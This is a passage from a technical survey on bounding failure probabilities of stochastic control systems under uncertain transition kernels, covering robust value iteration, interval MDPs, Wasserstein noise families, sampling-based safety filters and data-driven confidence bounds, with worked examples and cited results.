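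In some families, covering every kind of switching costs nothing. In the random walk from 3 that steps up with probability 0.4, suppose instead that the probability p of stepping up can take any value up to 0.4, and can vary with the state, the time and the past. The expected next value of 1.5^x is

1.5^x × (1.5p + (1 − p)/1.5) = 1.5^x × (2/3 + 5p/6),

which is at most 1.5^x whenever p ≤ 0.4. The certificate 1.5^x − 1 therefore proves a failure probability of at most 4.2 percent for all these walks. This is also the exact worst case, since the original walk belongs to the family. Static and dynamic uncertainty agree here because the same value, p = 0.4, is the most dangerous at every state.

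### Small errors over short and long runs

Suppose an analyst has computed the failure probability for a kernel P, but the true kernel Q is slightly different. Measure the error in each row by the L1 distance, Σ_{s'} |Q(s' | s) − P(s' | s)|, and suppose that it is at most η at every state. Over a horizon of H steps, the failure probabilities under P and Q then differ by at most

H × η/2.

To see why, let h_n and k_n be the probabilities of failing within n steps under P and Q. At a state outside U and T,

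k_n(s) − h_n(s) = Σ_{s'} Q(s' | s) (k_{n−1}(s') − h_{n−1}(s')) + Σ_{s'} (Q(s' | s) − P(s' | s)) h_{n−1}(s').

The first sum is an average of the differences with n − 1 steps left, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum is the error added by one step. An L1 distance of η means that Q moves a probability of at most η/2 from some next states to others. Since h_{n−1} lies between 0 and 1, this changes the average of h_{n−1} by at most η/2. The difference is zero when no steps are left, so with H steps left it is at most Hη/2. The bound also holds if Q changes from step to step, as long as it stays within η of P.

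The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose that under P the process stays in a safe state forever, and under Q it moves from that state to the unsafe set with probability 0.0001 per step. Then η is 0.0002, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 10 percent. The true difference is 9.5 percent.

Over an infinite horizon, the same pair of kernels has failure probabilities of 0 and 1. Making the error smaller only delays the failure. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, show that the same problem arises for any process that can stay in a safe set forever with positive probability. At each step, with a small probability δ, they replace the next state with a draw from a fixed distribution that sometimes lands outside the safe set. However small δ is, the probability of staying safe forever drops to zero from every state,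 even though it was 1 or arbitrarily close to 1 from some states before the change. They use this to explain why error bounds for grid methods, which grow linearly with the horizon, don't extend to infinite runs.

Even with a terminal set, the problem remains if some runs never end. In the earlier chain with the trap w, adding a one-in-a-billion chance per step of moving from w into U raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.6. Suilen and colleagues note that, for this reason, methods for families of kernels often assume that all members allow the same transitions. An interval from 0 to 0.001 violates this assumption because it includes kernels that allow the transition and kernels that don't.

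If runs under P end quickly, a small error in the kernel has only a small effect on the failure probability, even without a deadline. The two failure probabilities differ by at most η/2 times the average length of a run under P, which can be shown by following the error along runs of P instead of Q. The walk from 3 lasts 12.9 steps on average. If the true probability of stepping up is 0.41 instead of 0.40, then η is 0.02, and the failure probability can change by at most 12.9 percentage points. It actually rises from 4.2 to 5.3 percent.

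Tkachev and Abate give a condition that ensures such an ending. Suppose that, from every safe state outside T, the probability of still being in those states after m steps is at most ρ < 1. The average length of a run is then at most m/(1 − ρ), and stopping the calculation after n steps misses at most

m/(1 − ρ) × ρ^⌊n/m⌋

of the probability. If these states form a closed and bounded set and the kernel varies continuously with the state, some m and ρ satisfy the condition exactly when the set contains no smaller set that the process can never leave. Traps are thus the only obstacle in this setting.

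### The cost of ties between rows

A static family whose rows depend on each other can have a much lower worst case than its hull, but that worst case can be very hard to calculate. For convex families and discounted rewards, Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a fixed controller as solvable in polynomial time if the family is rectangular and NP-hard if it isn't. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

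Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. Each vertex is treated as a state, and the family contains every kernel that moves only along the graph's edges and whose probabilities of entering each state add up to 1. This last condition makes the kernel's rows depend on each other and ensures that the average time to return to the starting vertex can't exceed the number of vertices. A kernel can return in exactly that many steps in every run only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

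The proof concerns discounted rewards, but the same construction works for failure probabilities. Let each visit to the starting vertex, including the first, end the run safely with probability 0.5, and let each move between vertices fail with probability 0.1. The failure probability is highest when returns to the start are as slow and regular as possible. For a four-vertex graph, it reaches 25.6 percent if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle and stays below that otherwise. A program that could always calculate the static worst case could therefore determine whether any given graph has such a cycle.

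The step-by-step recursion doesn't solve this problem because it takes the worst row at each state separately, and those rows may not belong to one kernel in the family, so it computes the worst case over the hull. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such a recursion gives the right answer in general only for rectangular families, in which rows for different states are independent, though rows for different actions at the same state may depend on each other. Some other families work if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but each has the same worst-case values as some rectangular family, so the dependence between rows for different states doesn't make the result less pessimistic.

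When the kernel is fixed but unknown, and the list of possible kernels is short, evaluating a given controller is easy because an analyst can calculate its failure probability under each kernel. Designing a controller is still hard. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best controller for the worse of just two kernels is NP-hard. A good controller may need memory to infer from past transitions which kernel applies. If the kernel can change at every step, and the change can depend on the current state, past transitions are not a reliable guide to the next kernel, and a stationary controller is optimal. This problem is therefore often easier to solve than the one with a fixed, unknown kernel.

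### Choosing between static and dynamic uncertainty

Dynamic uncertainty is the safer assumption, since its bound holds whether or not the kernel changes, but the bound is more pessimistic. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, argue that practical problems usually call for the static model. Their example is an aircraft controller that must work for a range of geometries, masses and atmospheric conditions. The aircraft's geometry doesn't change from one second to the next, so a controller designed to survive such changes gives up performance without any benefit. The PRISM slides also describe dynamic uncertainty as often unrealistic, depending on the time scales involved.

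Whether that argument holds depends on the quantity. An aircraft's geometry may be constant, but its mass falls as it burns fuel, and the weather can change within minutes. InnoCube's wheels could fail to respond for up to 20 seconds after power-on, long enough to matter in a two-minute manoeuvre. A static model in which each wheel either works or doesn't would miss the moment when one starts to respond. If the analyst knows how a quantity changes, they can include it in the state, and only the remaining unknowns need a family. Otherwise, they have to allow for dynamic uncertainty or find evidence that the change is too slow to matter.

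Assuming static uncertainty also requires stronger justification than a good fit to data. In the four-state example, many complete runs under kernel 1 and many under kernel 2 would show no failures. Failure depends on whether the kernel can change between A and B, and runs without a change contain no evidence about that.

The assumption is hardest to justify for a controller that keeps learning, because learning is useful when the environment stays the same. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, and an unknown kernel determines which one leads to a reward. If the kernel is static, the controller can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. If the kernel can change before every choice, the controller can do no better than guess each time. An engineer who deploys a learning controller is therefore likely to believe that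 the physical kernel is static, and may be right.

That belief doesn't carry over to the closed-loop kernel, which can change with every update. A separate proof for each version of the controller is enough if updates happen only between runs, because each run then has one kernel. These proofs don't cover an update in the middle of a run. The common-certificate theorem can cover such updates because they depend only on past data, but its conditions must hold for every closed-loop kernel that learning might produce. That includes the kernels of versions that choose bad actions in states they would never have reached on their own.

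## How is a bound computed that holds for every kernel in a family?

For a rectangular family, the recursion for the failure probability needs only one change. Let F(s) be the closed set of next-state distributions that the family allows at state s under the fixed controller. Outside U and T, the recursion now uses the most harmful of them:

h_n(s) = max_{p in F(s)} Σ_{s'} p(s') h_{n−1}(s').

As before, h_n is 1 on U and 0 on T. This method, called robust value iteration, gives the highest probability of failing within n steps under dynamic uncertainty. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest such probability, and the true probability lies between the two.

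If the controller draws its action at random, a program can find the worst distribution for each action separately and average the results. This is too pessimistic if the actions share an unknown quantity. Suppose one action fails with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A controller that picks each action half the time fails with probability 0.5 whatever x is, but treating the actions separately gives a bound of 0.9. Suilen and colleagues describe a similar gap, which depends on whether the worst case may be chosen after the action is known.

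### The worst distribution at one state

The maximisation at each state is called the inner problem. Suppose three successors have estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values of h_{n−1} are 0, 0.3 and 1. The estimated one-step value is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.16. Now let F(s) contain every distribution on these successors within L1 distance 0.1 of the estimate. Such a distribution can move at most 0.05 of the probability, half the radius, between successors. The worst case moves all 0.05 from the successor with the lowest value to the one with the highest. The probabilities become 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, and the one-step value rises to 0.21.

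If the lowest-value successor has less probability than the shift requires, the rest comes from the next lowest. With a radius of 1.6, the shift is 0.8, of which 0.7 comes from the first successor and 0.1 from the second, and the value rises to 0.93. When the shift is small enough to come entirely from the lowest-value successor, the increase is half the radius times the difference between the highest and lowest values. The error bound in the previous section is based on a difference of 1 everywhere, so the recursion gives a tighter bound wherever the successors are about equally dangerous.

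In an interval MDP, each probability has its own lower and upper limit, and a short algorithm solves the inner problem:

1. Give every successor its lower limit.
2. Sort the successors by h_{n−1}, with the highest value first.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper limit, until the probabilities add up to 1. The last one raised may stop short of its limit.

With a margin of 0.05 on each of the same estimates, the lower limits are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, which leaves 0.15 of probability to distribute. The most dangerous successor gets 0.10 of this, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.15. The next gets the remaining 0.05, and the safest stays at 0.65. The value is again 0.21.

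With three successors, these intervals describe exactly the same family as the L1 ball. With four, they allow two probabilities to rise by 0.05 while the other two fall by 0.05, an L1 distance of 0.2. Intervals limit each probability but not the total change, so they become looser as the number of successors grows.

The sorting algorithm also avoids listing the corners of F(s), whose number can grow exponentially with the number of successors. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that the inner problem can be solved in polynomial time for many other families, including those defined by any list of linear constraints.

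### The random walk with an uncertain step

Suppose the probability of stepping up in the walk between 0 and 10 can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and can change at every step. Higher states always have higher values of h_{n−1}, so the solution to the inner problem is always 0.45. The robust failure probability is therefore that of a fixed walk in which each state adds 0.55/0.45 = 11/9 times as much failure probability as the state below it did. From state 3, it is

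((11/9)^3 − 1) / ((11/9)^10 − 1) ≈ 12.8 percent,

compared with 4.2 percent for the nominal walk. The lowest possible value, with a probability of 0.35 throughout, is 1.1 percent. A margin of 0.02 instead of 0.05 gives a robust bound of 6.7 percent, and a margin of 0.10 gives 30 percent. The error bound based on the average length of a run is much looser. The L1 error is 0.1 and the nominal walk lasts 12.9 steps on average, so that bound allows an increase of 64.5 percentage points, to about 69 percent.

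The function V(x) = 1.5^x is no longer a valid certificate. When the probability of stepping up is 0.45, its expected next value is

1.5^x × (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55/1.5) ≈ 1.042 × 1.5^x,

so it grows by 4.2 percent per step. The function (11/9)^x − 1 works instead. Its expected value stays constant or falls for every probability up to 0.45, and it proves the bound of 12.8 percent. Robust value iteration finds this certificate automatically: its limit h is at least as large as the expected next value of h under every distribution in F(s), so h satisfies the conditions for the whole family.

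### Infinite horizons and shared transitions

Without a deadline, the values h_n still rise towards a limit. For families defined by finitely many linear constraints, such as intervals and L1 balls, Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that this limit is the worst-case failure probability. For other closed families, they assume that every member allows the same transitions, so only the probabilities are uncertain.

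One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. At each step, a process enters U with probability p and T with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. If p is positive, the failure probability is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which is 91 percent for p = 0.1 and 99 percent for p = 0.01. At p = 0, the process never moves and the failure probability is zero. If the family contains the kernel for every p from 0 to 0.1, the failure probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no kernel in the family has the highest failure probability.

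In practice, it is also hard to know when to stop, since every h_n is too low. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that PRISM and another solver, IntervalMDP.jl, stop once the values barely change, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a process that fails with probability 10^(−7) per step and ends safely with the same probability eventually fails with probability one half. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 10^(−6) would stop after one step and return 10^(−7).

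Starting the robust recursion from 1 everywhere outside T again gives an upper bound, but this bound can remain too high however long the recursion runs. Suppose the family allows two distributions at a state. One keeps the process there, and the other leads to U with probability 0.1 and to T with probability 0.9. The worst-case failure probability is 0.1, since staying forever is not a failure, but the upper bound remains at 1 because the process may never reach T.

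If all kernels allow the same transitions, this state can't occur. The kernels then share one transition graph, so the graph search used for a single kernel works for the whole family, and the upper and lower bounds converge to the same value.

The solver by Meggendorfer and colleagues guesses an upper bound slightly above the current lower one and then checks the guess, so it doesn't need to start its upper bound at 1. If another step of the recursion raises none of the guessed values, they form a common certificate and are therefore a proven upper bound.

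### From a continuous system to intervals

For a continuous system, the analyst first divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state. No cell may lie partly inside U or T. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings et al., 2026) describes the standard construction. The probability of moving from cell C to cell C' depends on the system's position x in C, so the lower and upper limits are the smallest and largest values over all x in C. For a given controller π, these are the minimum and maximum of P(C' | x, π(x)).

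Discretisation produces an interval of transition probabilities even if the kernel is known exactly. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + w, where w is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and states above 0.6 are unsafe. The probability that the next state is unsafe is then 0.5x − 0.1, which ranges from 0.10 to 0.20 across a cell from 0.4 to 0.6. Shrinking the cell to 0.4 to 0.5 halves the width of the interval.

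Now suppose the noise may also have an unknown shift of up to 0.02 in either direction. The interval for the original cell becomes 0.08 to 0.22. Discretisation accounts for 0.10 of its 0.14 width, and true uncertainty accounts for the other 0.04. Smaller cells reduce only the part due to discretisation.

The intervals must hold under dynamic uncertainty even if the physical kernel never changes. The system may be at a different position each time it returns to a cell, so a different probability from the interval may apply. Robust value iteration allows the probability to change between visits.

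Most work on interval MDPs searches for a controller instead of checking a given one. The search assigns each cell the action with the best worst case, so the resulting guarantee applies to the new controller and not to a neural network that has already been trained. The search can also choose actions that avoid cells with wide intervals, but a verifier has to use the network's actions even when they lead into those cells.

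Riccardi and colleagues also search for a controller, but their theorem applies to given controllers as well. They assign a set of actions to each cell and take the smallest and largest transition probabilities over all positions in the cell and all actions in the set. The bounds then hold for every stationary controller that always picks from these sets. They let an optimiser choose among these actions during the run to save energy. A verifier could instead bound a network's outputs in each cell with interval arithmetic and use that range as the set of actions.

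The experiments show that such bounds can deteriorate quickly. The table gives the certified reach-avoid probability from selected starting states and the time to build the interval MDP on a laptop.

| System | State variables | Cells | One action per cell | Largest action sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 441 | 99.9% (7 s) | 89.8% (12 s) |
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,400 | 99.1% (744 s) | 74.4% (904 s) |
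| Dubins car | 3 | 4,400 | 99.7% (19 s) | 12.1% (2,523 s) |

The noise distribution is known in all three systems, so with one action per cell, any gap between the certified and true probabilities comes from discretisation. This gap is at most 0.9 percentage points. With larger action sets, the bound also covers controllers that choose poorly within them, and it worsens abruptly as the sets widen. For the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle, sets three quarters as wide in each direction still gave a bound of 99.2 percent. A network whose output changes sharply within a cell would have a wide set there and could get a similarly poor bound, even if the network is safe.

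### Uncertain noise

An engineer may have only a few recorded disturbances, or may expect the noise to change after deployment. L1 balls are unsuitable for continuous noise because the L1 distance between a distribution on ten recorded values and any smooth distribution is 2, the largest possible, however closely the values match the smooth distribution.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The order-2 version is the square root of the smallest average squared distance over all ways of moving the probability. If the noise is always 0 under one distribution and always 0.001 under another, their Wasserstein distance is 0.001, although their L1 distance is 2.

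A Wasserstein family contains every noise distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of a nominal one. It allows large deviations if they are rare. Moving a probability m over a distance D adds mD² to the squared Wasserstein distance, which can't exceed ε², so m is at most (ε/D)². For example, at most 0.25 percent of the probability can move by 0.1 when ε = 0.005, and at most 2.25 percent when ε = 0.015.

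Gracia, Boskos and colleagues apply such families to reach-avoid problems in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022). They first build an interval MDP for the nominal noise, which contains the discretisation error. They then add every distribution over cells that can be obtained from one in the interval MDP by moving probability, provided that the amounts moved, each multiplied by the squared distance between its old and new cells, sum to at most ε². The distance between two cells is measured between their closest points. This guarantees that the family is large enough, but it also makes the distance between adjacent cells zero, so the ε² limit doesn't restrict moves between them. Some of the extra width therefore comes from the grid, and finer cells would reduce it.

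The inner problem is now a linear programme with roughly N² unknowns for N cells. Its dual is much smaller. For a nominal distribution q over cells and any price μ ≥ 0, the one-step failure value is at most

με² + Σ_j q_j max_i (h_i − μ c_ij),

where h_i is the current failure value of cell i and c_ij is the cost of moving probability from cell j to cell i. Each unit of probability moves to the cell with the highest failure value after subtracting the price of getting there. The lowest bound over all μ is exact. For example, if all probability starts in a cell with h = 0, and the only dangerous cell has h = 1 and lies at distance D, then μ = 1/D² gives (ε/D)², the limit found above. Every μ gives a valid bound, so a program can stop its search for the best price at any time. Gracia and colleagues use a version that also covers the intervals for q.

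The test case was a vehicle moving in two dimensions, with a grid of 1,600 cells, eight possible directions and a horizon of 40 steps. The nominal noise consisted of ten samples. The width below is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the reach-avoid probability, averaged over all cells.

| Family | Radius ε | Average width | Time for the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.005 | 0.05 | 76 s |
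| Wasserstein | 0.010 | 0.18 | 94 s |
| Wasserstein | 0.015 | 0.33 | 93 s |
| Separate intervals | 0.005 | 0.83 | 3.9 s |

A standard linear-programming routine needed 10.1 hours for the first row. Gracia and colleagues report practically the same controller and upper bound for the first three rows, which use the same grid. Discretisation alone can therefore account for at most about 0.05 of the width. At the largest radius, at least 0.28 of the 0.33 comes from enlarging the family of noise distributions, although a finer grid would reduce this part too, by making the cost of movement more accurate. No run uses a radius of zero, which would separate the two sources completely.

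The last row has a third source of width because it stores the same noise distributions, on the same grid, as separate intervals for each pair of cells. Each upper limit assumes that the whole budget is used to move probability into that one cell. If 100 dangerous cells lie at a distance of 0.1, the Wasserstein family with ε = 0.005 can move a total of 0.25 percent of the probability to them. The intervals can allow 0.25 percent for each cell, or 25 percent in total. At least 0.78 of the width of 0.83 therefore comes from using intervals, and neither better data nor a better controller would remove it.

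The recursion also works without a deadline. Gracia and colleagues prove that it converges to the worst-case reach-avoid probability without assuming that all kernels allow the same transitions. This matters when the noise is estimated from samples, because the true noise may take values that don't appear in them. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, because every step underestimates the probability of success.

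They tested this on a system that switches between five linear modes, using 3,600 cells. With a radius of 0.013, the average width was 0.13 and the calculation took 19.5 minutes. When the standard deviation of the nominal noise was almost seven times larger, the width was 0.47, even though the radius was only 0.0013. They attribute the increase to the noisier system. The small radius suggests that the grid contributes much of this width, but again no run with a radius of zero confirms it.

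### Solver speed and the number of dimensions

Solving a large interval MDP is fast. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, present a solver that runs the recursion in parallel on a graphics processor. Different states don't depend on each other within one step, and the program also parallelises the sorting and the assignment of probabilities within each inner problem. They compared it with other tools on 35 models, the largest of which had tens of millions of transitions. For 200 steps on the largest model, the times were:

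| Solver | Time |
|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics processor | 30 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl, ordinary processor | 372 s |
| PRISM | 1,235 s |
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 s |

Guaranteed accuracy doesn't have to take much longer to compute. The solver by Meggendorfer and colleagues, which computes both bounds to within 10^(−6), took 88 seconds on an interval model with 217,155 states, while PRISM took 40. On another model, it took 78 seconds and PRISM took 111. It also solved models with more than a million states in under a minute.

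As with learned certificates, the main limit is the number of state variables. Splitting the InnoCube satellite's nine-dimensional state space into a million cells gives fewer than five divisions per variable. With cells that large, the intervals would probably be too wide to prove anything useful, however fast the solver is.

### Safety filters that sample

A safety filter avoids the grid by checking only the current state during operation. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a high-performance controller, which may be unsafe, with a backup controller that brings the system to a safe region and keeps it there with high probability. At each step, the filter searches for the latest time at which the system can still switch to the backup.

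For each candidate switching time, the filter simulates many runs with nominal noise. Let H be the smallest safety margin in a run, which is negative if the run fails, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of H with respect to the noise. The family contains every distribution that can be obtained by moving each nominal noise sequence by at most β. Then

worst-case Pr(H < 0) ≤ nominal Pr(H ≤ Lβ).

This is because each noise sequence from the true distribution can be paired with a nominal one at most β away. If the true sequence causes a failure, the margin under its nominal partner is at most Lβ. The filter therefore only has to count the simulated runs with a margin of Lβ or less, add an allowance for sampling error, and compare the result with the permitted failure probability, without searching for the worst distribution.

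This family is stricter than the one used by Gracia and colleagues because it limits every movement instead of the average movement, so it excludes rare disturbances far larger than any in the nominal distribution.

In simulations of a vehicle avoiding two obstacles from 25 random starting states, the filter kept 96 percent of runs safe, while the same type of filter without allowances for noise kept 16 percent safe. A check took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 7.3 seconds per step for a robust planning method. In a separate test, increasing robustness by raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

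The filter also ran on systems far too large for a grid. On a model of a racing car with seven state variables and noise based on recorded laps, it raised the share of safe half-laps from 76 to 92 percent. On a model of an F-16 fighter jet with 12 state variables, it raised the share of safe flights through a canyon from 40 to 88 percent, using about 12 milliseconds of computation per step.

The guarantee is weaker than a bound from robust value iteration. Cherenson and colleagues prove that each approved switching time meets the failure limit with a chosen confidence level, which was 90 percent in several experiments. This guarantee covers each check separately, but a run contains many checks, and they note that covering a whole run would need stricter limits at each step. The backup controllers for the racing car and the jet were designed by hand and not verified, and the car's Lipschitz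 constant was estimated from 100 recorded laps. The results for these two systems are therefore evidence from simulation, not proven bounds on the failure probability.

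## How can the family of kernels be estimated from data?

An analyst rarely knows the limits on the transition probabilities in advance and usually estimates them from recorded transitions. A finite record can be unrepresentative, so a guarantee based on data contains two probabilities. ε bounds the chance that a run fails, and δ bounds the chance that the data were so unrepresentative that the bound ε is false. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

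If an analyst reports a failure probability of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the 1 percent refers to the random disturbances in a future run, and the 95 percent refers to those in the collected data. If many analysts repeated the procedure with fresh data, at most about 5 percent of them would report a false bound, and a false bound can be wrong by any amount. If engineers deploy a system whenever its bound, computed with confidence 1 − δ, is at most ε, the probability that they approve it and its first run then fails is at most ε + δ. At 95 percent confidence, a failure bound of one in a million therefore adds little assurance, because δ alone is 0.05.

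### One unknown probability

In the walk between 0 and 10, let the probability p of stepping up be unknown but the same at every state. The walk went up in a fraction p̂ of n recorded steps. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far p can lie above p̂:

Pr(p ≥ p̂ + c) ≤ e^(−2nc²).

Setting the right side to δ gives the margin c = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). An upper limit on p is enough because the failure probability rises with p. The table assumes p̂ = 0.40 and 95 percent confidence.

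| Observed steps | Margin c | Upper limit on p | Failure bound from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.522 | 39.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.439 | 10.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.412 | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.404 | 4.6% |

If p is exactly 0.40, the true value is 4.2 percent. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as much data. Higher confidence requires much less additional data, because the margin depends on δ only through its logarithm. With 10,000 steps, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence raises the bound from 5.6 to 6.5 percent.

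These bounds assume that all states share one p. If each of the nine states between 0 and 10 may have its own p, the analyst needs nine upper limits that are all correct at once. The probability that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities (the union bound), so allowing each limit an error probability of at most 0.05/9 keeps the total within 0.05. If the 10,000 steps are spread evenly, each state has about 1,111 of them, and the failure bound rises from 5.6 to 12.4 percent. With 1,000 steps, it rises from 10.2 to 54 percent. Most of the increase comes from having only a ninth of the data for each state.

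### Several possible next states

When a state has more than two possible successors, the analyst can bound the L1 distance between the observed frequencies p̂ and the true distribution p. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates the standard inequality, by Tsachy Weissman and co-authors, for S possible next states and n samples:

Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ c) ≤ (2^S − 2) e^(−nc²/2).

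The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ underestimates the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^S such sets, and p̂ is always exact for the empty set and the full set. For each of the others, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an underestimate of at least c/2 by e^(−nc²/2), so the union bound gives a total of (2^S − 2)e^(−nc²/2). For two next states, *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows that the result is the same as a two-sided Hoeffding interval.

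The previous section used an L1 ball of radius 0.1 around an estimated distribution over three possible next states. Achieving that radius at 95 percent confidence takes 958 samples. It takes 1,986 with ten possible next states and about 139,000 with a thousand. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues derive tighter inequalities in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2018).

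A kernel has one such distribution for every state and action, so the analyst applies the union bound again. For 1,000 state-action pairs with three successors each, every pair needs 2,340 samples instead of 958, for a total of 2.3 million. The resulting family is rectangular, so robust value iteration applies to it. The confidence level doesn't fall as runs get longer, because if the family contains the true kernel, the robust bound is valid for every step of every run.

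The formulas assume that n is fixed before data collection starts. If the data come from running a controller, the number of visits to each state is itself random. An analyst who checks the bound repeatedly and stops when it looks good also gets many chances to be misled. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) solves this with a union bound over every possible number of visits. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a radius that is valid for all n simultaneously:

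√( (2/n) (1 + 1/n) ln(√(n+1) (2^S − 2)/δ) ).

For three successors and 958 samples, this gives 0.131 instead of 0.1, and the analyst may stop at any time.

### Intervals from samples of the noise

In a continuous system, the next state can take infinitely many values. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into cells and estimates an interval MDP from samples of the noise. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extends the method. The dynamics must be linear and known, with additive noise w whose distribution is unknown.

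Each action in the interval MDP has a target point d. From any point in a cell, the controller computes the input that would take the system exactly to d if there were no noise. The next state is then d + w, where w is the noise, regardless of where in the cell the system started. Unlike in the previous section, discretisation therefore doesn't widen the intervals, and their whole width comes from estimation. However, the controller must be able to steer to d from every point in the cell, so the guarantee again covers only a controller built for this purpose.

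The program shifts the same N noise samples to each target point and counts how many land in each cell. From each count, it computes an interval that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − β. This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, with an error probability of β/N instead of β. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every count, whereas this interval narrows as the count approaches 0 or N. If none of 800 samples lands in a cell and β = 10^(−9), the upper limit is 3.5 percent, compared with 11.6 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. Near a probability of one half, Hoeffding's interval is slightly narrower.

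In the largest test, a satellite had to dock with another without hitting a third. The model had six state variables, 158,125 cells and about 6.4 million distinct intervals. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, the union bound requires a β of about 7.9 × 10^(−9). With 3,200 noise samples, the method guaranteed a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.56, while simulations gave 0.74. Badings and colleagues deliberately chose strong noise.

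A second test used a drone in turbulence, also with six state variables. The guarantee reached the required 0.75 with 3,200 samples. However, β was 0.01 for each interval, so a union bound over 100 or more intervals gives no overall confidence. The search started with 25 samples and doubled the number until the guarantee was high enough, up to a limit of 12,800. A strict analysis would also have to add up the error probabilities of as many as ten rounds.

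The drone test still shows why intervals matter. When the team treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, the calculated chance of success was much higher than the rate the controller achieved in simulation. With intervals, the simulated success rate stayed above the guaranteed minimum.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, used the same kind of interval with an overall confidence of 99 percent. They point out that a single recorded trajectory can supply all the samples, since subtracting the predicted next state from the observed one leaves the noise. For two spacecraft docking tasks with four state variables, they obtained guarantees of 0.80 and 0.86. Adding a fixed stabilising controller reduced the number of transitions in the model by 79 and 85 percent. The first guarantee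 fell only to 0.79, but the second fell to 0.007 because the stabilising controller steered towards unsafe states.

### Guarantees for unlimited runs

An interval MDP can give bounds without a deadline, but it needs a grid. Certificates avoid the grid, and an analyst can fit them to sampled disturbances. But if such a certificate allows a probability v of error at each step, its guarantee for K steps is (1 − v)^K, which tends to zero as K grows. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, overcame this limit for systems with known, continuous dynamics whose disturbances all lie in a known, closed and bounded set D. The distribution over D can be unknown.

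The first step is to look for a robust invariant set, which is a set of safe states that no disturbance in D can make the system leave. A run that enters this set stays safe forever, whatever the distribution of the disturbance. The set can therefore serve as a terminal set, so the data only have to cover the steps before the run reaches it.

For those steps, they search for a bounded function W that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

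W(next state) ≥ γ W(s), with γ > 1,

at every safe state s outside the invariant set. If this held for every disturbance, W would grow by a factor of at least γ per step. Since W is bounded, a run that starts with W ≥ b > 0 would have to enter the invariant set within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps, where H is an upper limit on W at safe states outside the invariant set.

Requiring the growth condition for every disturbance is often too strict, so Wu and colleagues require it only for N sampled ones. With confidence 1 − δ, the condition then fails with probability at most v per step. The theorem used earlier for sampled constraints gives the required N, which is inversely proportional to v. A solver enforces the condition for each sampled disturbance at all relevant states, whereas in the earlier uses the samples were states or state-action pairs, so the conditions could fail in some region.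 The probability of staying safe forever is then at least (1 − v)^K, where K doesn't increase with the length of the run.

In a two-dimensional example, the largest robust invariant set covers 10 percent of the safe set. With v = 0.03, 1,528 samples and 99.9 percent confidence, Wu and colleagues certified a region that covers 87 percent. The guarantees for their regions with K = 1, 5 and 15 are 97, 86 and 63 percent, respectively. An earlier method without an invariant set certified almost the whole safe set, but its guarantee falls below 5 percent after 100 steps. In a six-dimensional example, the new method gave a guarantee of at least 80 percent on 19 percent of the safe set, while the invariant set covers 6.5 percent.

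High guarantees require far more data. For 99.9 percent with K = 5 in the two-dimensional example, v would have to be about 0.0002, which would take about 229,000 samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, which already took three minutes with 1,528 samples.

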